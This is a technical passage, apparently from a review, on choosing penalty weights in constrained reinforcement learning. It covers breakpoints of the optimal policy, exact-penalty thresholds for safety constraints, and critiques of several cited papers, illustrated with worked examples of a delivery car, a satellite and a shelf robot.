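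Bayraktar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for a different set of problems, with finitely many states, a continuous range of actions and general discounting. They add a bonus for entropy, which rewards the agent for acting randomly. The best response to any future policy is then a single smooth formula that gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy is the best response to itself, and equilibria of the original problem are obtained in the limit as the bonus shrinks to zero. Their framework allows a constant $\lambda$ with separate discount factors for reward and cost, provided that rewards and transition probabilities do not change too abruptly with the action. It does not directly cover a weight that depends on the state from which the agent judges. They also find that the need for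 randomness arises only in time-inconsistent problems, since a deterministic policy does just as well with ordinary discounting.

Finding an equilibrium under construction B may be much harder than finding an optimum under construction A, where a finite problem is a linear program. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* shows that computing a stationary equilibrium of a general stochastic game is complete for FIXP, a class of problems equivalent to finding a fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations. The games from construction B could be easier because only one player chooses at a time.

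The finite result does not automatically carry over to continuous states, which almost every robot has. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) concludes that discounted games beyond the finite case may have no stationary equilibrium. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) explains where the usual proof fails. The standard fixed-point theorem requires convexity, but the set of equilibrium payoffs at a given state need not be convex, since the average of two equilibrium payoffs may not be an equilibrium payoff. Construction B would also need infinitely many players, one for each state.

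*Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2016) derives a system of equations for such equilibria that replaces the usual Bellman equation, and *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) develops the theory for objectives that depend on the state. *Quantitative Convergence of Markov Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Controlled Diffusions* proves that discrete-time equilibria approach a continuous-time one with an error proportional to the time step, but the proof requires a smooth continuous-time equilibrium that is already verified. Neural-network versions of construction B have no such verified equilibrium, so the existence of an equilibrium remains an assumption for them.

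## How the best policy changes as the weight rises

These existence problems do not arise when there is one constant weight, one discount factor, and finitely many states and actions. Both constructions then have the same optimal policies, at least one of which is deterministic, and the designer has only the weight to choose.

### One straight line for each policy

A policy $\pi$ with expected reward $J_r(\pi)$ and expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ has the penalised score $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$, leaving out $\lambda d$ as before. Neither expectation depends on $\lambda$, so a graph of the score against the weight is a straight line. It starts at the policy's reward and falls at a rate equal to the policy's cost. The best score at any weight is the height of the highest line:

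$$G(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)\big]$$

The maximum needs to consider only deterministic policies, and a finite problem has finitely many of them. $G$ is therefore piecewise linear, and it never gets steeper as the weight rises. The optimal policy changes only at the breakpoints, the weights where two linear pieces meet.

Suppose a delivery car can take route A, B or C, or stay parked (D).

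| Policy | Reward, cost | Score at $\lambda=0.5$ | at 1 | at 2 | at 6 | at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 | −20 | −30 |
| B | 7, 3 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 | −11 | −17 |
| C | 6, 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy A is optimal below a weight of 1, C between 1 and 6, and D above 6. Each breakpoint is the difference in reward between two policies divided by their difference in cost, which is $4/4 = 1$ for A and C and $6/1 = 6$ for C and D. B is better than A only above 1.5 and better than C only below 0.5, so it is never optimal.

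Raising the weight from 1.1 to 5.9 does not change the policy, because the car takes route C throughout. Raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 switches the car from route A to route C and cuts the expected cost from 5 to 1. At exactly 1, the two routes have the same score, so either is optimal.

In *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, Sun and Pappas (2026) prove the same structure for a scheduler that decides which sensor should report to a remote controller. They minimise the long-run average error plus a weighted penalty on transmissions, so their curve follows the lowest line at each weight instead of the highest. Their numerical example has 729 states and six actions, which makes about $10^{567}$ deterministic policies. The transmission frequency in that example stayed constant over ranges of the weight, and each constant value matched the slope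 of a segment of the curve.

An algorithm can find the breakpoints without listing every policy. In the car example, solving the MDP at a weight of 0 gives A, and solving it at 10 gives D. Their lines cross at 2, where both score 0. Solving at 2 gives C, which scores 4, so at least one other policy is optimal between A and D. C's line crosses A's at 1 and D's at 6. Solving at those two weights finds no policy that scores higher than the crossing points, so the search ends after five solutions, without encountering B. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (Luo and Pappas, 2024) uses this kind of search to find the one breakpoint needed for a given budget. Repeatedly halving an interval of weights also works, but it only approximates the breakpoint, which the crossing of two lines gives exactly.

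### Why cost and reward can only fall

In the example, a higher weight never leads to a higher cost or a higher reward. Two inequalities prove this in general. Take weights $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$, with optimal policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and write $R_1, C_1$ and $R_2, C_2$ for their expected rewards and costs. At its own weight, each policy does at least as well as the other:

$$R_1-\lambda_1C_1\ \ge\ R_2-\lambda_1C_2$$

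$$R_2-\lambda_2C_2\ \ge\ R_1-\lambda_2C_1$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(C_1-C_2)\ge 0$. Hence $C_1\ge C_2$, so the expected cost falls or stays the same as the weight rises. The first inequality also rearranges to $R_1-R_2\ge\lambda_1(C_1-C_2)$. The right side cannot be negative, so the expected reward also falls or stays the same.

The argument extends beyond finite problems to random policies and continuous states, provided that an optimal policy exists at both weights. In an MDP, it applies to each starting state separately, because one policy can be optimal from all of them. If the agent uses such a policy at each weight, a higher constant weight cannot reduce the expected cost when starting on clear roads while increasing it when starting in fog.

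The guarantee covers only expected cost, and other measures of harm can get worse. Suppose one route earns 10 and incurs a cost of 10 on one trip in ten, while another earns 9 and incurs a cost of 0.5 on every trip. Their expected costs are 1 and 0.5, so the car switches to the second route when the weight passes 2. The expected cost halves, but the share of trips with some cost rises from 10% to 100%. Raising the weight has therefore made things worse if the designer mainly cares about the probability of any breach.

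The same inequalities also show how much reward the agent gives up. When the cost changes,

$$\lambda_1\ \le\ \frac{R_1-R_2}{C_1-C_2}\ \le\ \lambda_2$$

When raising the weight changes the best policy, the reward lost per unit of cost removed lies between the old weight and the new one. Each further reduction in cost therefore loses at least as much reward per unit as the one before. For the delivery car, removing each of the first four units of cost loses one unit of reward, and removing the last unit loses six.

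Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this trade-off by training policies at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated robot tasks. They found that the results were very sensitive to the weight and that the best weight depended heavily on the task. In a navigation task where the robot had to reach a goal, policies trained at the best fixed weight for a cost limit of 25 earned an average reward of 23.8 at a cost of 25.5. Those trained at the best weight for a limit of 10 earned 5.8 at a cost of 8.5, a loss of about 1.06 reward per unit of cost removed. In a second navigation task, where the robot had to push a box, the corresponding averages were 4.96 at a cost of 28.1 and 0.88 at a cost of 11.9, a loss of about 0.25 per unit. At a weight of 0.5, the low-cost policy would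 therefore score higher in the pushing task and the high-cost one in the goal task. These rates are rough, because results varied a lot between training runs, particularly in the pushing task.

Trained policies are also only approximately optimal, which weakens the guarantee. If each policy's score is within $\epsilon$ of the best for its weight, the same addition gives

$$C_2\ \le\ C_1+\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$$

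Neighbouring weights in the sweep by Spoor and colleagues differ by about a fifth, which is about 0.02 for weights near 0.1. At that spacing, if each policy's score fell 0.1 short of the optimum, the policy trained with the higher weight could have a cost up to 10 units higher. If cost rises with the weight, imperfect training is therefore a more likely explanation than an error in the theory.

### Beyond the last breakpoint

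Let $C_{\min}$ be the lowest expected cost of any policy, and let $R_0$ be the highest reward among the policies that achieve it. A deterministic policy with a higher cost $C$ and a reward $R$ can beat this combination only while

$$\lambda<\frac{R-R_0}{C-C_{\min}}$$

There are finitely many such ratios, and the largest, if positive, is the last breakpoint. Above it, the agent minimises cost first and uses reward only to break ties, so raising the weight further does not change the best policy.

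All minimum-cost policies incur the same penalty, so reward alone breaks the tie between them. If the delivery car could also drive round the yard, for a reward of −2 and no cost, staying parked would score 2 more at every weight.

The size of the budget has no effect in this limit. With a budget of 1, the car could take route C and earn 6, but at any weight above 6 it stays parked. A very large weight on a signed violation is therefore a poor fit for a bounded-risk constraint. It suits a zero-violation constraint if some policy incurs no cost, because the agent then picks the policy with the highest reward among those that never breach the constraint. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that a finite penalty is enough to produce this result in deterministic systems where the agent must avoid a set of failure states.

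Small differences in cost can push the last breakpoint much higher. If we add a route with a reward of 3 and an expected cost of 0.001, it beats staying parked until the weight reaches 3,000, up from the previous last breakpoint of 6. Weights of that size greatly magnify errors in a learned cost value. With a weight of 10,000, an error of 0.001 shifts the score by 10, the whole reward of route A. Massiani and colleagues also warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical difficulties, even though they do no harm in theory.

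If no policy can avoid the cost, the agent's behaviour in the limit depends on how the designer defines that cost. Massiani and colleagues use a single cost of 1 at the moment of failure, discounted by the time until failure. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a crash after two steps has a discounted cost of 0.81, and a crash after five steps has a discounted cost of 0.59. If a crash is inevitable, an agent that minimises cost first will delay it as long as possible, even if the later crash is more violent. A designer who wants a gentle crash would have to make the cost depend on the speed of impact.

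### The policy that no weight selects

If the delivery car has a budget of 3, route A exceeds it, and B earns the most of the remaining routes, with a reward of 7. But no weight leads the agent to choose B. With a weight below 1 it chooses A and exceeds the budget, and with a weight above 1 it earns at most 6.

Tossing a fair coin before each trip to choose between A and C does better than B. The expected cost is $(5+1)/2 = 3$, the same as B's, and the expected reward is $(10+6)/2 = 8$, one more than B's. The coin toss therefore scores one more than B at any weight. Its score is the average of the scores of A and C, so at least one of them must also score higher than B, which is why B is never the best policy.

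On a graph of reward against cost, B lies below the straight line from A to C. The upper convex hull, the boundary formed by stretching a string over the points from above, runs from D through C to A. With a linear penalty, the optimal policy is always on this boundary. Allowing random policies does not raise the boundary, because a random policy above it would beat every deterministic policy at some weight, but an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

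B is still a sensible choice if the operator rules out randomness. No other deterministic policy matches its reward at the same or a lower cost, so B is Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine owner with a similar preference. Two sites each yield a different mineral, and a third yields some of both but less overall. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but it can lie below the hull, where no pair of mineral prices makes it the best choice. This limitation affects a lot of work, since linear weighting is by far the most popular way to combine objectives in MDPs, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

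Randomised policies remove part of the problem. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the achievable combinations of objectives form a convex polytope in a discounted MDP with stationary policies, and concludes that each point on its convex front can be recovered with some linear weight. For the even mixture of A and C, that weight is 1. But every other mixture of the two is also optimal at 1, so, as in the two-state crossing example, the weight alone does not determine which mixture is right.

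Continuous states can make random choice between policies unnecessary. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that the values of deterministic policies form a convex set under a condition called non-atomicity, which roughly means that no single state has positive probability. A car could then choose route A or C based on a distant decimal place of its starting position. This has the same effect as a coin toss, so it might not satisfy an operator who banned randomness for the sake of accountability.

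A penalty that is nonlinear in cost can make B the best policy. With a budget of 3, the rectified penalty applies to A's two units of excess and is zero for the other three policies, so B has the highest score of the four above a weight of 1.5. But such a penalty on an expected total has no ordinary Bellman equation, and applying a threshold separately in each state is not a safe substitute. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Under Stochastic State Transitions* (2020) describes an agent that discards actions below a required level on one objective and then takes the fastest of the rest. The agent settles on a policy that the intended one Pareto-dominates.

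### Weights and units

Because a breakpoint is a reward difference divided by a cost difference, the weight has units of reward per unit of cost. Multiply every reward by $\alpha > 0$ and every cost by $\beta > 0$, and the score becomes

$$\alpha J_r-\lambda\beta J_c=\alpha\Big(J_r-\frac{\lambda\beta}{\alpha}J_c\Big)$$

The factor $\alpha$ outside the brackets does not affect which policy is best, so each breakpoint is multiplied by $\alpha/\beta$. Suppose the delivery car's routes stay the same, but the designer changes the rewards from euros to cents. The breakpoints move from 1 and 6 to 100 and 600, and a weight of 2 now selects route A instead of C. If the designer keeps the rewards in euros but measures costs in units a tenth of the size, the breakpoints move to 0.1 and 0.6, and the same weight keeps the car parked.

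A weight that worked in one task is a poor guide to another. In the experiments by Spoor and colleagues, rewards came close to 50 in one navigation task and stayed well below that in the other three, but they reached several thousand in some of the tasks where robots run under a speed limit, so the same range of weights may not cover the same part of the trade-off in both kinds of task. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) proposes a training method that is invariant to the relative scales of reward and cost, which makes tuning easier.

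Even in fixed units, a weight may mean little by itself if several constraints overlap. Sun and Pappas limit both the total number of transmissions and the number from each sensor, so two weights penalise each transmission from sensor 1. When they loosened that sensor's own limit past a certain point, the weight on that limit dropped from 3.86 to 0 and the weight on the total rose from 0 to 3.86. The sum of the two weights was still 3.86, and only the sum affects when the scheduler uses sensor 1.

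## A fixed penalty that is large enough

Once the weight passes the last breakpoint, increasing it further does not change the optimal policy. Under a zero-violation constraint, the simplest method is therefore to choose a weight that is certainly large enough and keep it fixed. The designer can then apply any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a second training loop to adjust the weight while the policy is still changing. The weight only has to exceed a threshold, whereas a binding positive budget would require the designer to find $\lambda^*$ exactly.

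The earlier argument for a last breakpoint relied on there being finitely many deterministic policies. A robot with continuous states has infinitely many, and their discounted costs can be arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a policy that drives safely for 1,000 steps and then crashes has a tiny discounted cost. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues show that a finite penalty can still make such a policy suboptimal. Discounting shrinks the gain from a late crash by the same factor as the penalty, so the ratio of gain to penalty stays bounded.

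### Leaving must be worth less than staying

The result applies to deterministic dynamics with bounded rewards. If the agent enters a failure state, it receives a penalty $p$ once and the episode ends, so $p$ is a constant penalty weight on a cost of 1 at the moment of failure. The main assumption is that an agent outside the feasible set will fail within $T_f$ steps, whatever it does. For example, a car with a top speed of 15 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² needs at most 1.5 seconds to stop, so if it can no longer stop before a wall, it will hit the wall within that time.

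The proof compares the best possible result of leaving the feasible set with the worst possible result of staying. Let $R_{\text{leave}}$ be the highest reward for any action that leads out of the feasible set or starts outside it, and let $R_{\text{stay}}$ be the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent inside. Let $V_{\min}$ be the lowest value, over all feasible states, of the best safe policy. If $V_p$ is the optimal value with the penalty included, the condition is

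$$R_{\text{leave}}+\gamma\sup_{\text{infeasible}}V_p\;<\;R_{\text{stay}}+\gamma V_{\min}$$

When the penalty is large enough, every action that leaves the feasible set has a lower value than an action that stays, so no optimal policy leaves. Policies that stay incur no penalty, so the agent chooses the one with the highest reward, which solves the constrained problem.

A large enough $p$ always makes the condition true. From an infeasible state, the agent can collect at most $R_U$, the highest reward available there, for $T_f+1$ steps. It must also pay the penalty, and the delay can shrink that payment to no less than $p\gamma^{T_f}$. Hence

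$$V_p\le R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}-p\,\gamma^{T_f}$$

Raising $p$ lowers the left side of the condition without limit and leaves the right side unchanged. Solving for $p$ gives the threshold

$$p^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right]$$

For every $p>p^*$, every optimal policy of the penalised task is safe and also optimal for the constrained task. A smaller penalty may also work, because the formula compares the most rewarding exit with the least rewarding safe state, and these may be far apart in the state space.

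### Why short-sighted agents need larger penalties

Suppose $R_U$ and $R_{\text{leave}}$ are 1, $R_{\text{stay}}$ and $V_{\min}$ are 0, and $T_f = 5$. The threshold is then about 9.8 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 127 at $\gamma=0.5$. It is higher at $\gamma=0.5$ because heavier discounting shrinks the penalty much more than the rewards. An agent that leaves the feasible set can collect seven rewards of 1, and the penalty arrives with the last one. At $\gamma=0.9$, the rewards are worth 5.2 in total and each unit of penalty counts for 0.53. At $\gamma=0.5$, the rewards are worth 2.0 and each unit of penalty counts for 1/64.

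| Longest time to failure, $T_f$ | $p^*$ at $\gamma=0.99$ | at $\gamma=0.9$ | at $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 127 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 4,095 |

The table also shows that penalising a failure early lowers the threshold. If the designer can recognise a doomed state as soon as the agent enters it and apply the penalty there, $T_f$ falls from 5 to 0, and the threshold at $\gamma=0.5$ falls from 127 to 3. Massiani and colleagues likewise conclude that when one infeasible state leads to another, it is better to penalise the first.

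Far-sighted agents can need larger penalties too, if staying safe means collecting negative rewards. In one of their examples, a robot drives along a shelf. Suppose it starts at the ledge and earns −1 per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away, where the reward is zero. If it drives off the ledge instead, it earns +1 per second during a one-second fall and then pays $p$. Without discounting, the safe route is worth −5 and the fall is worth $1-p$, so the penalty must exceed 6. If a reward $t$ seconds away has weight $e^{-t/\tau}$, their formula gives a threshold of about 27 for $\tau=0.25$, 4.2 for $\tau=1.5$ and 5.4 for $\tau=10$. The threshold is highest for $\tau=0.25$ because the penalty comes a second later and is heavily discounted. It rises again between $\tau=1.5$ and $\tau=10$ because more of the negative reward from the drive counts.

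The choice of rewards can greatly change the threshold. In another example, a satellite with a weak thruster must stay between distances of 1 and 15 from a planet, with $\gamma=0.6$. If it earns 1 at a stable position at distance 10 and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 whenever its distance is within 1 of that position, at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. If the reward discourages high speed and thruster use, the penalty has to be 136, because some safe states then have low values. A designer who shapes the reward to speed up learning may therefore need a much larger penalty without realising it.

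### Two other ways to bound the penalty

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reach a similar bound with a penalty that never ends. Their unsafe states are absorbing, which means that the agent stays there and pays $C$ at every step, for a total of $C/(1-\gamma)$ on arrival. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and a doomed state leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps, their condition is

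$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

The proof leaves out the step on which the agent enters the doomed state, so the exponent should be $H^*+1$. For example, suppose $\gamma=0.5$, $H^*=1$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that the printed condition is $C>1$. The agent can stay safe for no reward, or it can receive a reward of 1 for entering a doomed state and 1 on the next step, then incur a penalty of $C$ on every later step. With $C=1.5$, the second plan is worth $1+0.5-0.75=0.75$, so the agent chooses it. The safe plan is better only when $C>3$.

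With the corrected exponent, the two theories give almost the same threshold. If $H^*=5$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total penalty on arrival must exceed 8.8 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 126 at $\gamma=0.5$. Both thresholds are exactly 1 below $p^*$, because the formula for $p^*$ also allows for a reward of 1 on the failure step.

Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. It learns several neural-network models of the robot's dynamics and uses them to simulate short continuations from states the robot has visited. It recalculates $C$ during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid), with $\gamma=0.99$, simulated continuations of ten steps and five training runs per method. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would already have encouraged safety.

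Their method earned returns similar to or better than those of several model-free safe methods, with a fraction of the violations. Such a bound requires modest penalties at this discount factor. With a horizon of ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the printed condition requires about 0.11 per step, or 10.6 in total. A ten-step horizon also covers the missing step if the true $H^*$ is at most nine. But the results do not directly test the theory, which assumes the worst next state that the models allow. In practice, averaging over the models worked better, probably because the worst case was too cautious and discouraged exploration.

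Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow random dynamics. Their episodes have no discounting and end in either a safe or an unsafe terminal state, and they define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of an unsafe ending. They propose giving the agent a reward just below the following value, the Minmax penalty, when it reaches an unsafe state:

$$\bar R=\min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{K}\Big\}$$

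The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies under which the episode is sure to end. For each pair of policies, there is a state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most. The controllability $K$ is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs. Read literally, the published definition gives $K=0$ whenever two different policies are equally safe at every state, so the minimum has to exclude such pairs.

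If the range of rewards includes zero, $D(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$ is the most reward an unsafe policy could gain over a whole episode. Dividing this by the smallest difference in risk gives an upper bound on the last breakpoint, which is also a reward difference divided by a cost difference. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, an unsafe ending is one step away and the safe goal is two steps away. Without randomness, $D=2$ and $K=1$, so the unsafe ending must be worth less than −2. If it is worth −1, the agent chooses it to finish sooner. If the best policy were only 25 percentage points safer than the alternative, the same diameter would require a penalty four times as large.

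They also claim that with any weaker penalty, the optimal policy is unsafe for every task reward. This can be true for at most some task rewards, because a task that mainly rewards reaching the safe goal may need no penalty at all.

Computing $D$ and $K$ would require knowing every policy, so their algorithm sets $K$ to 1 and estimates the penalty as the lowest value observed so far minus the highest. They first tested it on a small grid with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's chosen one a quarter of the time. The agent earned 1 at the goal and −0.1 per step, and they averaged results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Among fixed penalties between 0 and −5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a harder navigation task, where any collision ended the episode, they compared it with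 an unconstrained method and two constrained ones over ten runs. The learned penalty sharply reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns.

Their update rule can also push the penalty up indefinitely, although they do not report this. In a state where every action leads to failure, the learned value approaches the current penalty. The rule then sets the next penalty to this learned value minus the highest value seen so far. If that highest value is positive and the agent keeps returning to such states, the penalty never stops growing.

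### Exact penalties on an expected total

A constant can also recover the optimum for a positive budget, if it multiplies the rectified violation of the expected total cost. The agent then maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\kappa\max\{0,\,J_c(\pi)-d\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed coefficient. This is an exact penalty for a CMDP with strong duality whenever $\kappa>\lambda^*$, which means that its maximisers are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem.

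To prove this, let $J^*$ be the best reward within the budget. By strong duality, no policy has $J_r(\pi)-\lambda^*(J_c(\pi)-d)$ above $J^*$. A policy that exceeds the budget by $e$ therefore has reward at most $J^*+\lambda^*e$. After the penalty, its score is at most $J^*-(\kappa-\lambda^*)e$, which is below $J^*$ because $\kappa>\lambda^*$. A policy within the budget incurs no penalty, so its score is at most $J^*$. With several constraints, the coefficient must exceed the largest of their dual-optimal weights.

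For the delivery car with a budget of 3, the dual-optimal weight is 1, and the best policy chooses route A or route C with equal probability.

| Coefficient $\kappa$ | A | B | C | D | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 7.5 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

At a coefficient of exactly 1, route A exceeds the budget but still ties with the coin toss. At every coefficient above 1, only the coin toss is optimal. If the operator bans randomness, the threshold rises to the 1.5 found earlier for route B, because strong duality can fail when only deterministic policies are available.

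With this exact penalty, the problem no longer has an ordinary Bellman equation. No reward for individual states and actions could make the coin toss the only optimal policy, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

Training can instead follow the gradient of the whole objective. This is the gradient of reward alone when the total cost is below the budget and the gradient of $J_r-\kappa J_c$ when it is above, so the algorithm has to estimate the total cost to know which one applies. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) explains that such methods need separate estimates of the constraint's value and its gradient, and that the mismatch between them causes bias. The kink in the penalty also causes error. If a policy's cost is exactly at the budget and the estimate is one unit too high or too low with equal probability, the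 average penalty is $\kappa/2$ when it should be zero.

As *CSPO* (2026) notes, smoothing the kink makes the penalty inexact, because smooth penalties such as a quadratic typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity. In the delivery example, a mix of A and C with excess $e$ scores $8+e-\kappa e^2$ under a quadratic penalty. The score is highest at $e=1/(2\kappa)$, which is 0.25 at $\kappa=2$ and still 0.05 at $\kappa=10$.

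Even a penalty with a kink can behave like a quadratic one if it accumulates over time. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) studies a penalty that accumulates at a rate proportional to the distance outside the permitted region, and observes that it allows excursions at any finite strength. A simple calculation suggests why. If a vehicle crosses the boundary at speed $v$, goes a distance $\delta$ beyond it and returns at the same speed, the distance integrated over time is $\delta^2/v$. The penalty for a very small excursion is therefore very small, whereas *Safe Value Functions* applies a fixed penalty for any entry into the failure set.

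In *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) try to combine the two shapes, using a linear penalty near the limit, where it can be exact, and a quadratic one far beyond it, where a steeper penalty brings the policy back faster. They compared their method with five others on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three runs each. Their method generally met the limit sooner and with better returns. A Lagrangian method had higher returns with two of the running robots, but its cost swung well above the limit.

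The version they trained departs from the exact penalty by replacing the rectified violation $x$ with $\log(1+e^x)$, which is still 0.69 when the policy is exactly at the limit, and by raising the coefficient during training. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) keeps the penalty's kink at the limit and proves exactness for each policy update, but it also changes the coefficient on a schedule. The theorem establishes that a large enough constant exists, but both teams found it useful in practice to approach that constant gradually.

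### When the designer does not know enough

All these thresholds depend on quantities that are hard to obtain, such as the longest time to failure or the dual-optimal weight. A designer with a zero-violation constraint can use an overestimate, which elementary physics sometimes provides. For the car with a top speed of 15 m/s, the 1.5-second limit is 15 steps of 0.1 seconds. With rewards between 0 and 1, and the other two terms zero as before, $p^*$ is about 18 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 45 at $\gamma=0.9$, and finding these values doesn't require mapping the feasible set.

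The map can also come from the penalty alone. If the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty works, and an agent with the exact values can recognise the feasible set because only infeasible states have negative values. In the satellite example with a penalty of 1, however, the actions that kept the satellite safe scored 0 and the best of the other actions scored −0.0054, so a small error in the learned values could hide the difference.

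In some systems, failure can be inevitable but take arbitrarily long. One example is a quantity $x$ that grows at a rate of $x-u$, where the control $u$ can be at most 1 and failure occurs at $x=2$. Failure is inevitable from any starting point above 1, but it takes up to 4.6 time units from $x=1.01$ and up to 9.2 from $x=1.0001$. This time increases without limit as the starting point approaches 1, so the formula gives no finite threshold. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not cover continuous-time models with smooth dynamics of this kind and leave the extension open. They argue that real systems often fail within a bounded time even when a useful model of them predicts otherwise. Their satellite simulation avoids the problem by dividing the states into a finite grid.

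A more basic difficulty arises when random dynamics give every policy some chance of failure. No state is then certain to be safe, and a very large penalty makes the agent minimise the chance of failure however much reward it loses. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in such cases and recommend a bounded-risk constraint instead. *ROSARL* accepts the minimum-risk policy as the goal, which suits a task where the agent has to finish and every failure is equally serious. Its guarantee requires a very large penalty when two policies differ only slightly in risk, because $K$ is then close to zero.

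Thomas and colleagues sketch a compromise that would allow only actions with a failure probability below some level $\rho$. They assume that every excluded action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their bound on the penalty only makes sense if $q\gamma^H>\rho$, but they also note that $q\le\rho$. These two inequalities contradict each other when $\gamma<1$, so for non-negative rewards no penalty meets their condition. The underlying problem is that an action just below the permitted risk and one just above it have almost the same expected penalty, so a small difference in reward can outweigh the difference in penalty.

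Randomness in the policy has a milder effect. Many algorithms, including the one that Thomas and colleagues adapted, add an entropy bonus that keeps every action possible. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty is exact with this bonus. If two actions are otherwise equal and the unsafe one scores 10 lower, an agent with an entropy weight of 1 still picks it about once in 22,000 choices. Over 1,000 such choices, the chance of at least one unsafe choice is about 4%. However, when the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as in the constrained problem, so a designer can train with the bonus and deploy only the most likely actions. In the paper's simulations, the bonus also led the agent to avoid states where few safe actions remained, which made it more robust to disturbances of its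 actions.

### The trouble with very large numbers

Even when a penalty doesn't change the optimum, it can make the optimum hard to find. When Thomas and colleagues set $C$ by hand, larger values reduced violations but made reward grow more slowly, and the lava experiments showed a similar trade-off. *CSPO* attributes part of the problem to noise, since a large coefficient increases the variance of the gradient and can make the policy overly conservative. Large weights also magnify errors in the learned cost value, as in the delivery example.

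The penalty need not be huge if the designer chooses the rest of the problem well. A larger discount factor reduces the penalty needed, provided the safe states don't have negative rewards. Starting the cost when failure becomes inevitable also reduces it. *Viability of Future Actions* makes this last point for a general class of costs and adds that such costs improve numerical conditioning.

An agent penalised only for actual collisions also has to crash many times before it learns where the danger is. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) instead samples states near a known danger and penalises the agent according to the share of those states in which its policy would choose the dangerous action. In the paper's robot navigation tests, this led to fewer collisions than penalising collisions alone. The method requires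 prior knowledge of which actions are dangerous, and because the penalty depends on the current policy, the contraction argument for a fixed reward no longer applies directly.

The case for a fixed penalty is weakest when neural networks approximate the values. The theorem requires the values of feasible states to be independent of what happens outside the feasible set, and Massiani and colleagues point out that approximation breaks this independence. Suppose the correct value is 10 just inside the boundary and −100 just outside. A network that smooths over this jump may make safe states look dangerous and dangerous states look acceptable, and raising the penalty makes the jump larger. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for controllers that use neural networks.

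## One weight tuned until the constraint is met

A large fixed penalty suits a constraint that allows no breach, but a positive budget needs one particular weight, which the designer rarely knows in advance. An algorithm can find this weight during training. The designer sets a budget for harm, such as 25 unsafe steps per episode, and the algorithm raises the weight when the agent exceeds the budget and lowers it when the agent stays below it. It has to find only this one number, however many states the problem has.

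### Finding the price is a second optimisation problem

As in the speed-limit example, the best penalised score at any weight is an upper bound on the constrained optimum:

$$g(\lambda)=\max_\pi\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big]$$

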